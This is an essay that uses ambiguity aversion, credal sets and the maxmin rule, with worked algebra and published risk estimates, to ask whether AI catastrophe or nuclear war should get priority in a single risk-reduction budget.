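# Does ambiguity aversion raise or lower the priority of AI risk relative to nuclear war?

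## The choice between two risks and the rules for making it

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for prospects whose value depends less on which probabilities turn out to be right. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with bets on coloured balls, but it bears on any decision where nobody is sure of the odds, including how to spend money on preventing a global catastrophe. A government or foundation may have to choose between funding work on artificial intelligence and work on nuclear war. The fear about artificial intelligence is that advanced systems could escape human control and cause human extinction.

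Probability estimates for the two risks rest on different kinds of evidence. Forecasters can base an estimate for nuclear war at least partly on the record of crises, false alarms and near misses (a frequency-anchored estimate). There is no record of AI catastrophes, so forecasters estimate AI risk mainly by reasoning about how such a catastrophe might happen (an argument-based estimate), and their estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Some people conclude from this that AI risk deserves a smaller share of funding, and others that it deserves a larger one.

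### Ellsberg's two urns

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated "risk", which people can measure with numerical probabilities, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. For decades it was unclear whether the distinction affected behaviour, because someone who says the odds are unknowable may still bet as though they had odds in mind. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a test in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, while the other may have anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random pays $100.

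People typically do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies a belief that the unknown urn yields red less than half the time, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

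Ellsberg admitted that he gathered these answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he met some people who were indifferent between the urns and a few who preferred the unknown one. The preference for the known urn is common but not universal. In recent experiments, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found choices as consistent with ordinary expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, with large differences between subjects. Where the preference occurs, it has some strength. Many of Ellsberg's respondents stuck to the known urn even after he lowered its share of red balls to 49 in 100, giving up a little chance of winning to know what the chance was.

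Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, a quality of one's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". The word now usually means uncertainty about what the probabilities are, as opposed to risk, where they are known. Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where information is scanty or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet all of these conditions. Forecasts of nuclear war meet them too, though less severely, so nuclear war is closer to an urn from which someone has already drawn a small sample than to the urn whose proportions are known.

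### Priors, credal sets and the maxmin rule

A *prior* is one complete assignment of probabilities to the ways the world might be. Given a prior $P$, and a number $u$ for how good each outcome is (its utility), the expected utility of an act $f$ is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU_P(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world, and $f(s)$ is the outcome of the act in state $s$. If winning the $100 has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a bet on either colour from the known urn has expected utility 0.5. An expected utility maximiser uses one prior and picks the act with the highest expected utility. The amount of evidence behind the prior does not affect the ranking of acts.

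Somebody facing the unknown urn may have no single prior to use. What they have is a *credal set*, the set of all the priors they treat as admissible. Ellsberg described its members as the distributions that a person's information "does not permit him confidently to rule out". The *maxmin rule* scores each act by its lowest expected utility across the credal set $C$, and picks the act whose score is highest:

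$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} EU_P(f)$$

For example, suppose a gambler knows that between 30 and 70 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red. If $p$ is the chance of drawing red, the credal set contains every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7.

- A bet on red has expected utility $p$. Its lowest value is 0.3, at $p = 0.3$.
- A bet on black has expected utility $1 - p$. Its lowest value is also 0.3, at $p = 0.7$.
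- A bet on either colour from the known urn scores 0.5 under every prior.

A gambler following the rule picks the known urn both times, which is Ellsberg's pattern. He scores each bet on the unknown urn with a different prior, treating the urn as 70% black when he considers red and 70% red when he considers black. He can therefore follow the rule without holding a pessimistic belief about the urn. Ellsberg called this attitude conservatism rather than pessimism, because his subject chooses as though the worst were more likely than his best estimate implies, but does not expect it.

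If the gambler tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn, the expected utility is $0.5p + 0.5(1-p)$, which is 0.5 whatever $p$ is. The mixture is therefore worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth only 0.3. Under a single prior, a mixture of two acts is never worth more than the better of them. The gain here comes from hedging, since each bet does well under the priors that hurt the other.

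Hedging is also central to the rule's formal justification. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a standard journal article in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, which they named uncertainty aversion, is that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. Another is that mixing each of two acts with the same sure thing never reverses their order. They proved that a person who meets these conditions and some routine ones, such as being able to rank any two acts and doing so consistently, chooses exactly as if they had a credal set and applied the maxmin rule to it.

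The theorem doesn't specify which priors belong in the set. As Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) point out in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, a larger set can mean either that the decision-maker has less information or that the decision-maker is more cautious about the same information. The two are easy to confuse in an argument about AI, where a wide interval may reflect the state of the evidence or the caution of the person who chose it.

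An older rule with almost the same name ignores probabilities and compares only the worst *outcomes*. It can't explain why people prefer some of Ellsberg's bets to others, because every bet has the same worst outcome, winning nothing. It also can't help someone decide which of two catastrophes to spend money on preventing if either could still happen whatever they choose.

### Two catastrophes and one budget

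Let $a$ be the probability that AI destroys humanity's future over some period, and $n$ the probability that nuclear war does. Assume that the two are independent, that the future has value 1 if humanity escapes both, and that it has value 0 otherwise. The expected value of the future is then

$$(1-a)(1-n)$$

Suppose the evidence allows any $a$ from 0.001 to 0.5 and any $n$ from 0.005 to 0.02. These numbers are illustrative. They give AI a wide range and nuclear war a narrow one, as published estimates broadly do, but nothing in the algebra depends on them. Every pair $(a, n)$ drawn from the two ranges is an admissible prior. This follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's own way of combining credal sets for independent matters, which is to pair each prior in one set with each prior in the other. (They also add all averages of those pairs. An average never falls below the lowest thing averaged, so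 for the maxmin rule the pairs are enough.)

There is one budget. It can cut either risk by a fraction $r = 0.1$, so that spending on AI turns $a$ into $0.9a$ and spending on nuclear war turns $n$ into $0.9n$. Compared with spending nothing, the AI option adds $ra(1-n)$ to the expected value of the future. AI risk falls by $ra$, and the reduction only pays off if nuclear war does not ruin things anyway. The nuclear option adds $rn(1-a)$ for the same reason. Subtract one from the other:

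$$ra(1-n) - rn(1-a) = ra - ran - rn + ran = r(a-n)$$

The cross terms cancel, and the AI option beats the nuclear one by exactly $r(a-n)$. For anyone with a single prior, then, the choice depends on nothing except which risk is larger. Four priors from the set show how this plays out:

| AI risk $a$ | Nuclear risk $n$ | Spend nothing | Cut AI risk | Cut nuclear risk | AI minus nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
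| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.9790 | 0.9791 | 0.9810 | −0.0019 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.9811 | 0.9811 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.9405 | 0.9455 | 0.9415 | +0.0040 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.4975 | 0.5473 | 0.4978 | +0.0495 |

The first and last rows show the extremes. The AI option's largest lead is about 26 times the nuclear option's largest lead. AI comes first if $a$ is above 0.02 and nuclear war comes first if $a$ is below 0.005, whatever the value of $n$.

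A credal set assigns no weights to the values inside it, so we cannot conclude from the AI range alone that AI probably comes first. Values above 0.02 fill some 96% of that range, but the length of an interval is a poor substitute for weights. Measured by orders of magnitude, which is how people often compare small probabilities, values from 0.001 to 0.02 take up nearly half of the same range.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) also assume that the value of the future is all-or-nothing, on the ground that once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less whether another does. The goal is then to maximise the product of the survival probabilities, and people find it hard to see how products behave. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%,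 because 0.09 × 0.40 is more than 0.04 × 0.80. Across the experiments, which had 2,072 participants in total, people gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

The other assumption is that the same money removes the same *fraction* of either risk. In Elga and colleagues' model, a given sum instead removes a fixed number of percentage points. If the budget took the same small amount $d$ off either risk, the AI option would lead by $d(a-n)$, so the ranking would still depend on which risk is larger, but the AI option's advantage would be much smaller. With $a$ at 0.5 and $n$ at 0.02, the AI option does 49 times as much good as the nuclear one under proportional cuts, but only about twice as much under equal absolute cuts. A sceptic might fairly doubt that one budget could remove as much as a tenth of a huge risk.

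### Less weight or more

One intuition is that unreliable probability estimates should count for less. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) carefully defend it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large one. For extinction by AI there is no comparable class of past events and no trusted model, so in their view the forecasts are guesses, and governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. If we set $a$ to 0.001 on those grounds, the nuclear option is the better choice for every admissible $n$.

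The opposite intuition is that a danger that might be enormous deserves more weight because nobody can rule it out. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point by asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is *high*. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible example, calls the wish to eliminate the worst case "tempting" when probabilities are unavailable. If $a$ is 0.5, the AI option is better under every admissible $n$.

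So the wide range for AI risk can support either side, depending on which end one looks at. Ellsberg's paper also offers support for both. His conservative chooser acts as though the worst outcome were more likely than it seems, which seems to favor giving AI risk priority. But Ellsberg also observes that the same rule biases people away from ambiguous ventures and towards strategies with "known risks", and that seems to put nuclear war first.

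Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with ambiguity aversion. The Effective Altruism Forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues for giving misaligned AI extra attention because, while the analysis stays murky, there remains a small chance that the danger is very large, even though clearer analysis would probably make it look less alarming. This is an ordinary expected utility argument. Someone who puts 96% of their confidence on $a = 0.001$ and 4% on $a = 0.5$ has an average of about 0.021. Since the formula $r(a-n)$ also holds for averages, this person should fund AI at every admissible $n$, even without ambiguity aversion. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that selection effects among forecasters inflate the published figures is a reason to lower one's best estimate, which someone indifferent to ambiguity could also accept.

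We can isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion by setting the best estimates of both risks equal, say at 1%, and making only the AI estimate ambiguous. The two risks then have equal priority under expected utility, so any remaining preference must come from the attitude to ambiguity. Humanity faces both risks, and the budget only determines which one is reduced, whereas Ellsberg's gambler can avoid the unknown urn altogether. His preference for the known urn is therefore a weaker argument for prioritizing nuclear war than it seems. Whether an ambiguity-averse person should reduce the risk they understand or the one they don't may even depend on whether they dislike ambiguity about how the world turns out or about how much their own money changes it.

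## Which probabilities belong in the sets

The maxmin rule requires a credal set, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't determine which one to use. In practice, people take the published estimates they find credible and use the lowest and highest as the ends of an interval. The interval depends on whose estimates they include and on whether those estimates describe the same event over the same period, which they often don't.

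Estimates that cover different periods or define the event differently still constrain one another, because a longer period or a broader definition cannot lower the probability. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10% has to put the chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100" at 10% or more. But a high figure for disempowerment by 2100 is compatible with almost any figure for extinction within ten years.

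### Estimates for AI

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The question set no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

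Estimates from named people span nearly the same range. The highest figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) come from two long-standing critics of AI development, Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, 10–20%. Many of these people give no date, and they don't all mean the same thing by doom. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column sceptical of such numbers, quotes him.

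At the low end, Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that AI has a 0.001% chance per year of causing extinction between 2025 and 2050. If that rate held until 2100, the total would be about 0.08%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which eleven sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), debated eleven people who were worried about AI. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was close to Grilo's total, at 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

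The newest panel figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, are for a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. An unconditional figure would presumably fall between the two. It still couldn't go straight into a calculation about the end of humanity's future, because humanity may recover from losing a tenth of its people, and AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing anyone.

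The worked example's range for AI therefore runs from 0.1%, which is close to what committed sceptics believe, to 50%, which several prominent people would call too low.

### The chance of nuclear war and the chance that it ends humanity

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley note a gap between two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 0.1%. The first estimate is fifty times the second, and almost all the relevant historical evidence concerns the first.

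Even for nuclear war, history provides limited guidance. Countries have used nuclear weapons in war in one year out of about eighty, a base rate of roughly 1.3% a year for any use at all. For a full-scale nuclear war, the count is zero. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament disagreed about which count to start from, and one team told the Forecasting Research Institute that the choice moved its estimates by an order of magnitude or more. Some forecasters used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in $N$ years, the record rules out only annual rates above about $3/N$, at the 95% confidence level. For 77 years without a nuclear war, the limit is about 3.9% a year, so the record alone is compatible with a 95% chance of at least one such war in the next 77 years.

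Near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis add information, but using them requires judging which incidents count and how likely each was to escalate. Most estimates that use them are well below the statistical limit. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for a US-Russia war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban one. At a constant rate, that is 1.5% to 31% over 75 years. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts for the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. Among 41 superforecasters, the median was 1%.

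There is no historical record of nuclear war causing extinction, so the estimate for that step rests on argument as much as any estimate for AI does. The probability depends largely on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Models give different estimates of how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, and nobody can test them. The probability also depends on whether people in remote places or the southern hemisphere could survive.

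Grilo's calculation shows how low the arguments can go. In 2024 he multiplied three numbers:

- a 1.31% chance per year that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus;
- a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food to feed everyone, from a simulation of how many weapons explode, what they hit and how much soot they send up;
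- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortfall leads to extinction.

The product is $5.53 \times 10^{-10}$ a year. He combined it with a far lower figure, $6.36 \times 10^{-14}$, which he had extrapolated from deaths in past wars, by taking the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{(5.53 \times 10^{-10}) \times (6.36 \times 10^{-14})} \approx 5.93 \times 10^{-12}$$

That is about 6 in a trillion a year.

The third factor has the largest effect on the result. Grilo takes it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. This gives a rate for ordinary years, and it seems optimistic to apply it to a year in which farms cannot feed the world. Luke Oman, co-author of a well-known study of nuclear winter, guessed 0.001% to 0.01% for a very heavy load of smoke, which is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure (though Grilo would expect a lower figure than Oman's for the lighter load in his own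 scenario). The averaging method also matters, because an ordinary average of the two annual figures, which someone who gave them even odds would use, is about 47 times the geometric mean.

If the rate stays constant, Grilo's figure adds up to about 5 in ten billion by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, roughly 1.6 million times that total, and the median nuclear expert put it at 0.55%, roughly 12 million times that total. Other published figures for extinction or existential catastrophe over about the same period range from 0.005% to 1.58%.

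The nuclear interval is far wider than the AI interval when measured by ratios. Its highest figure is about 35 million times its lowest, compared with about 1,300 times for the named AI estimates above, though including researchers who answered exactly 0% would make the AI ratio unbounded. In percentage points, the AI interval is wider, covering nearly the whole scale, while the nuclear figures all lie within 1.6 points of each other. The choice between the two budgets depends on percentage points, not ratios, because the AI option's lead is $r(a-n)$. Replacing the worked example's lowest nuclear risk, 0.5%, with Grilo's near-zero figure would raise that lead by only 0.0005. Anyone who finds Grilo or Ord persuasive should still extend the range downwards, since 0.5% to 2% covers only the upper part of the published estimates.

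### The same event by the same date

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is useful here because its organisers defined the events in the same way for both risks. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Forecasters made their last changes in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the AI numbers are out of date. The table combines the nuclear medians with the AI medians from Hadshar's summary, all for the period to 2100.

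| Event by 2100 | Forecasters | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |
| Catastrophe | Experts on each risk | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Extinction | Experts on each risk | 3% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Comparing the chance of catastrophe from one with the chance of extinction from the other can make either look more dangerous. The experts' figures of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 0.55% for nuclear extinction make AI look 22 times as dangerous, while their figures of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe and 3% for AI extinction make nuclear war look about 2.7 times as dangerous. People make such comparisons by accident because they usually associate "nuclear risk" with a war and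 "AI risk" with human extinction.

Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction (rough because the ratio of medians is not the median of the ratios). For nuclear weapons, the result is about 2% using the superforecasters' figures and 7% using the experts', compared with 18% and 25% for AI. Much of AI's higher extinction probability therefore comes from the belief that an AI catastrophe would be hard to survive, and there is no historical record to test that belief against either.

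The 2026 survey had no matching question about nuclear war, but it included one about a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI, leaving about a third for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%, and nuclear war could easily be the larger risk.

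### What the upper end does to the verdict

In the worked example, both options get their lowest score when both risks are at their upper ends, so the maxmin rule compares them there. With the nuclear upper end at 2% and the AI upper end at $A$, the AI option scores $0.1 \times (A - 0.02)$ higher.

| Upper end for AI | Score for cutting AI risk | Score for cutting nuclear risk | AI option's lead |
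|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9359 | 0.9329 | 0.0030 |
| 50% | 0.5390 | 0.4910 | 0.0480 |
| 95% | 0.1421 | 0.0491 | 0.0930 |

AI comes first in every row, but its lead in the last row is 31 times its lead in the first. The size of the lead affects how much the decision-maker should be willing to give up for the AI option. Estimates in the middle of the range don't affect the table. If new research persuaded most experts to lower their estimates from 5% to 1%, or to raise them to 30%, the table would stay the same as long as someone credible still held the highest estimate.

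An obvious objection to admitting every expert's view is that a single outlier could then decide where the money goes. Suppose that 1,320 researchers put AI risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 95%. The average is 0.17%, so someone who trusted the average would fund nuclear work for every nuclear risk in the range. A maxmin chooser who admits every expert's view would fund AI work, and by the same margin as if all 1,321 had said 95%. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because a researcher could win money for a field by announcing a higher number. Nuclear experts could do the same, and the budget would go to the field with the most alarmed expert.

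### Trimming, weights and tests

The simplest remedy is to drop the top and bottom 5% of the researchers' answers. This lowers the upper end for AI from 100% to 70%, and the AI option's lead from 0.098 to 0.068. A single respondent can no longer determine the upper end, because about 66 respondents gave 70% or more. Williams and colleagues go further and report medians, partly because outliers affect a median less. But a credal set that contains only the median is a single prior, so ambiguity aversion no longer affects the choice.

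The complaint also has less force in the actual case than in the invented one. To reverse the verdict, trimming would have to bring the upper end for AI below 2%. Since the researchers' median is 5%, that would mean discarding more than half of the answers, all from the top. At least among these researchers, maxmin would still favor AI without the few most extreme answers, though by a smaller margin.

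The range depends on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the same survey to the audience at Harvard University before the event began. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, ten times the researchers' median, but people who attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample. A decision-maker who surveyed only sceptical superforecasters might get an upper end below 2% and fund nuclear work. A trimmed range also depends on how many people hold a view, which is a poor guide to how good their reasons are. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 large language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Close agreement alone does not make this a better credal set than the researchers' own. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent and probably echo published surveys of experts.

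Instead of throwing an extreme view out, a decision-maker can give it little weight. Ellsberg's own 1961 rule did this: it mixed the person's best estimate with the worst case, in proportions that reflected their confidence in the best estimate. Let $m$ be the best estimate of AI risk, $A$ the highest published figure, and $\varepsilon$ the weight left over for views that differ from the best estimate. The upper end of the set is then

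$$(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon A$$

With $m$ at 1%, $A$ at 95% and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the upper end is 5.7%. No single person can raise it by more than five points, and the middle of the range matters again, because a change in $m$ moves the upper end almost one for one. But the ranking depends on $\varepsilon$, and whether it should be 1% or 5% can't be determined from surveys of forecasters. At 1%, the upper end drops to 1.94%, just under the nuclear 2%, and nuclear war comes first.

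A third remedy is to admit only probabilities that pass certain tests, some of which are easy to defend. Williams and colleagues dropped forecasts that contradicted each other, such as forecasts that the risk of catastrophe would fall whether or not an event happened. A decision-maker can also refuse estimates of exactly 0% and 100%, since by Bayes' theorem no evidence could change them. These tests barely narrow the AI interval, because an estimate of 95% or 99.9% can be coherent.

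Forecasters have no relevant track record that would help decide whose probabilities to include. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 forecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so the scores are no reason to exclude either group, although their median probabilities of AI extinction differ by a factor of eight. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it is still an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. More of the tournament's questions will resolve by 2030.

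The remaining option is to test the reasons behind each estimate. Ord reached his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that AI matches human abilities within a century by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Defending 95% the same way requires putting both factors at 95% or higher, and a decision-maker can ask for the argument behind each. This test seems the most promising because it examines arguments regardless of how many people accept them. But it gives the examiner a lot of discretion, and readers who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the AI figures are too unreliable for policy may doubt that anyone could apply it well. Any test must apply equally to both risks. Only the high estimates matter under the maxmin rule, so scrutinizing those for AI while accepting those for nuclear war would largely decide the comparison in advance.

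### Larger sets for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that the right set depends on the stakes of the decision. In his approach, a person has a family of credal sets, each contained in the next. The smallest set reflects everything the person is inclined to believe, including judgements they hold with little confidence. Each larger set drops the judgements held with less confidence and so admits more priors, until only the firmest judgements are left. The person applies the maxmin rule to the set that corresponds to the stakes.

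A tentative opinion is good enough to act on for a small bet, but when many lives depend on a decision, the person making it should rely only on what they are confident of, which means using a larger set of probabilities.

Someone whose best estimates are 0.5% for AI and 1% for nuclear war might, for a low-stakes decision, include probabilities from 0.3% to 0.8% for AI and from 0.8% to 1.2% for nuclear war. Judged by the upper ends, nuclear work is then better by 0.0004. For a high-stakes decision, they might use the worked example's ranges, with upper ends of 50% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. AI work is then better by 0.048, even though they have learned nothing new. The AI range widens more because they hold so few firm beliefs about AI, while at least some history constrains their nuclear estimate.

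Hill's approach therefore weighs against excluding extreme estimates, since it calls for the largest set in the cases where those estimates affect the verdict most. It doesn't require including all of them, though. Someone who is very confident that AI risk is below 50%, for reasons they can give, may keep that limit whatever the stakes, but they can't reject 95% merely because few people believe it.

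Which set applies depends on how a funder measures the stakes. If the stakes depend on the worst possible outcome, every decision about extinction has the highest possible stakes, and the largest set always applies. If they depend on how much the decision can change, a modest grant that lowers a risk by a thousandth of a percentage point has low stakes, and the smallest set applies. Under the second measure, the person above would give each of a thousand small grants to nuclear work, but would give the same total to AI work if they allocated it all at once.

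## Maxmin and the worst case for the world

Once a decision-maker has chosen a credal set, applying the maxmin rule is mostly arithmetic. With the ranges in the worked example, the rule favours AI work.

### Finding the worst prior

The expected value of the future is $(1-0.9a)(1-n)$ if the money goes to AI work and $(1-a)(1-0.9n)$ if it goes to nuclear work. Both expressions fall when either risk rises. Both options therefore have the same worst admissible prior, which puts each risk at the upper end of its range, and the same best prior, which puts each risk at the lower end.

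| Option | Lowest value ($a$ = 0.5, $n$ = 0.02) | Highest value ($a$ = 0.001, $n$ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.4900 | 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.9940 |
| Cut AI risk | 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.5390 | 0.9991 × 0.995 = 0.9941 |
| Cut nuclear risk | 0.5 × 0.982 = 0.4910 | 0.999 × 0.9955 = 0.9945 |

The maxmin rule uses only the column of lowest values, which gives AI work its lead of 0.048. Since the AI option leads by $r(a-n)$ under any single prior, its lead for any upper ends $a_H$ and $n_H$ is

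$$V(\text{AI}) - V(\text{nuclear}) = r(a_H - n_H)$$

If both risks are cut by the same proportion, the rule gives priority to the one whose interval has the higher upper end. The lower ends don't matter, and a larger cut only widens the lead.

The same prior is worst for every option here, so a maxmin chooser acts exactly like someone who is sure that AI risk is 50% and nuclear risk is 2%. Tossing a coin between the options therefore gains nothing. It helped Ellsberg's gambler because the worst prior for a bet on red was different from the worst prior for a bet on black.

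Which option is better depends on which prior in the set is used, so AI work wins partly because of the maxmin rule. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, choosing one act over another is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the priors is at least as high as the other's. By the first standard, either kind of work beats spending nothing, but neither beats the other, because nuclear work does more good if $a$ is 0.001 and AI work does more if $a$ is 0.5. Someone could accept the whole credal set, reject maxmin, and reasonably decline to rank the two.

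Maxmin favours AI work because AI work helps most under the priors on which the world is worst off. If $a$ is 0.001, removing a tenth of the risk hardly matters, but if $a$ is 0.5, it adds 0.049 to the expected value of the future. AI work therefore insures against the bad priors, shrinking the gap between the highest and lowest values from 0.504 to 0.455, while nuclear work leaves the gap almost unchanged. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, notes that an ambiguity-averse donor may want to give everything to one charity if doing so hedges against ambiguity already in the world.

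*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same structure. Before an election whose result is highly ambiguous, Catalina can build relationships with either of two parties. Afterwards she can improve the nation's welfare in proportion to the strength of her relationship with the winner. If she dislikes ambiguity about how well the nation will do, she should put her effort into whichever party would govern worse.

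### When maxmin overturns expected utility

Suppose a sceptic is 99% confident that AI risk is 0.1% and puts the remaining 1% on a risk of 50%. Their average is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00599$$

or about 0.6%. If their average for nuclear risk is 1.25%, the middle of the worked example's range, expected utility puts nuclear work ahead by 0.00065. Maxmin puts AI work ahead by 0.048, because 50% is still in the set.

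Under expected utility, the sceptic would favour AI work only if they gave the 50% figure more than about a 2.3% chance of being right. Under maxmin, they would favour it even if they gave that figure a one-in-a-billion chance.

Ignoring such definite weights needs a justification. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their rule to a criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems in which there is no prior or the experimenter does not know it. A sceptic who fully trusts the 99% and the 1% has a prior, so Wald's reason for using the rule does not apply to them, and the reversal should persuade only people who doubt the weights.

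Even then, a sceptic who is unsure of the weights need not consider the full range up to 50%. If they think the weight on 50% could be anything from 0.1% to 3%, their average for AI risk lies between 0.15% and 1.6%. If those averages form the credal set, nuclear work comes first under maxmin too, because 1.6% is below the nuclear upper end of 2%. AI work comes first only if they cannot rule out a weight above about 3.8%. A sceptic can therefore be ambiguity-averse and still fund nuclear work, provided they are confident enough that the high estimates are wrong.

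Maxmin can also reverse an expected utility ranking that favours AI work. Suppose everyone agrees that AI risk is exactly 1.5%, while nuclear risk still ranges from 0.5% to 2%, with an average of 1.25%. Expected utility then favours AI work by 0.00025, but maxmin favours nuclear work by 0.0005.

More ambiguity aversion does not always mean more money for AI, either. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, show that enlarging the set of probabilities behind a maxmin preference, in an appropriate sense, makes the preference more ambiguity-averse, meaning more inclined towards a sure thing over an act with an uncertain result. Neither AI work nor nuclear work is a sure thing, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them gains. If the highest probabilities in the set are 5% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, raising the nuclear one to 6% enlarges the set and moves the money from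 AI to nuclear work.

### Giving some weight to the best case

Someone who finds it excessive to look only at the worst prior can use the α-maxmin rule, which gives weight α to an act's lowest expected utility and weight 1 − α to its highest. Let $a_L$ and $n_L$ be the lower ends of the two intervals. The AI option leads by $r(a_H - n_H)$ at the worst prior and by $r(a_L - n_L)$ at the best one. Weighting the two leads and collecting terms gives

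$$r\Big(\big[\alpha a_H + (1-\alpha)a_L\big] - \big[\alpha n_H + (1-\alpha)n_L\big]\Big)$$

Each bracket works as an effective probability for one of the risks, and the larger one gets the money.

| α | Effective AI risk | Effective nuclear risk | AI option's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.6% | +0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 25.05% | 1.25% | +0.0238 |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | +0.0480 |

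The effective probabilities are equal when

$$\alpha = \frac{n_L - a_L}{(n_L - a_L) + (a_H - n_H)} = \frac{0.004}{0.004 + 0.48} \approx 0.008$$

AI work comes first for any α above that. If we lower the bottom end of the nuclear range to almost zero, as Grilo's estimate suggests, the AI range is higher at both ends and AI work comes first for every α.

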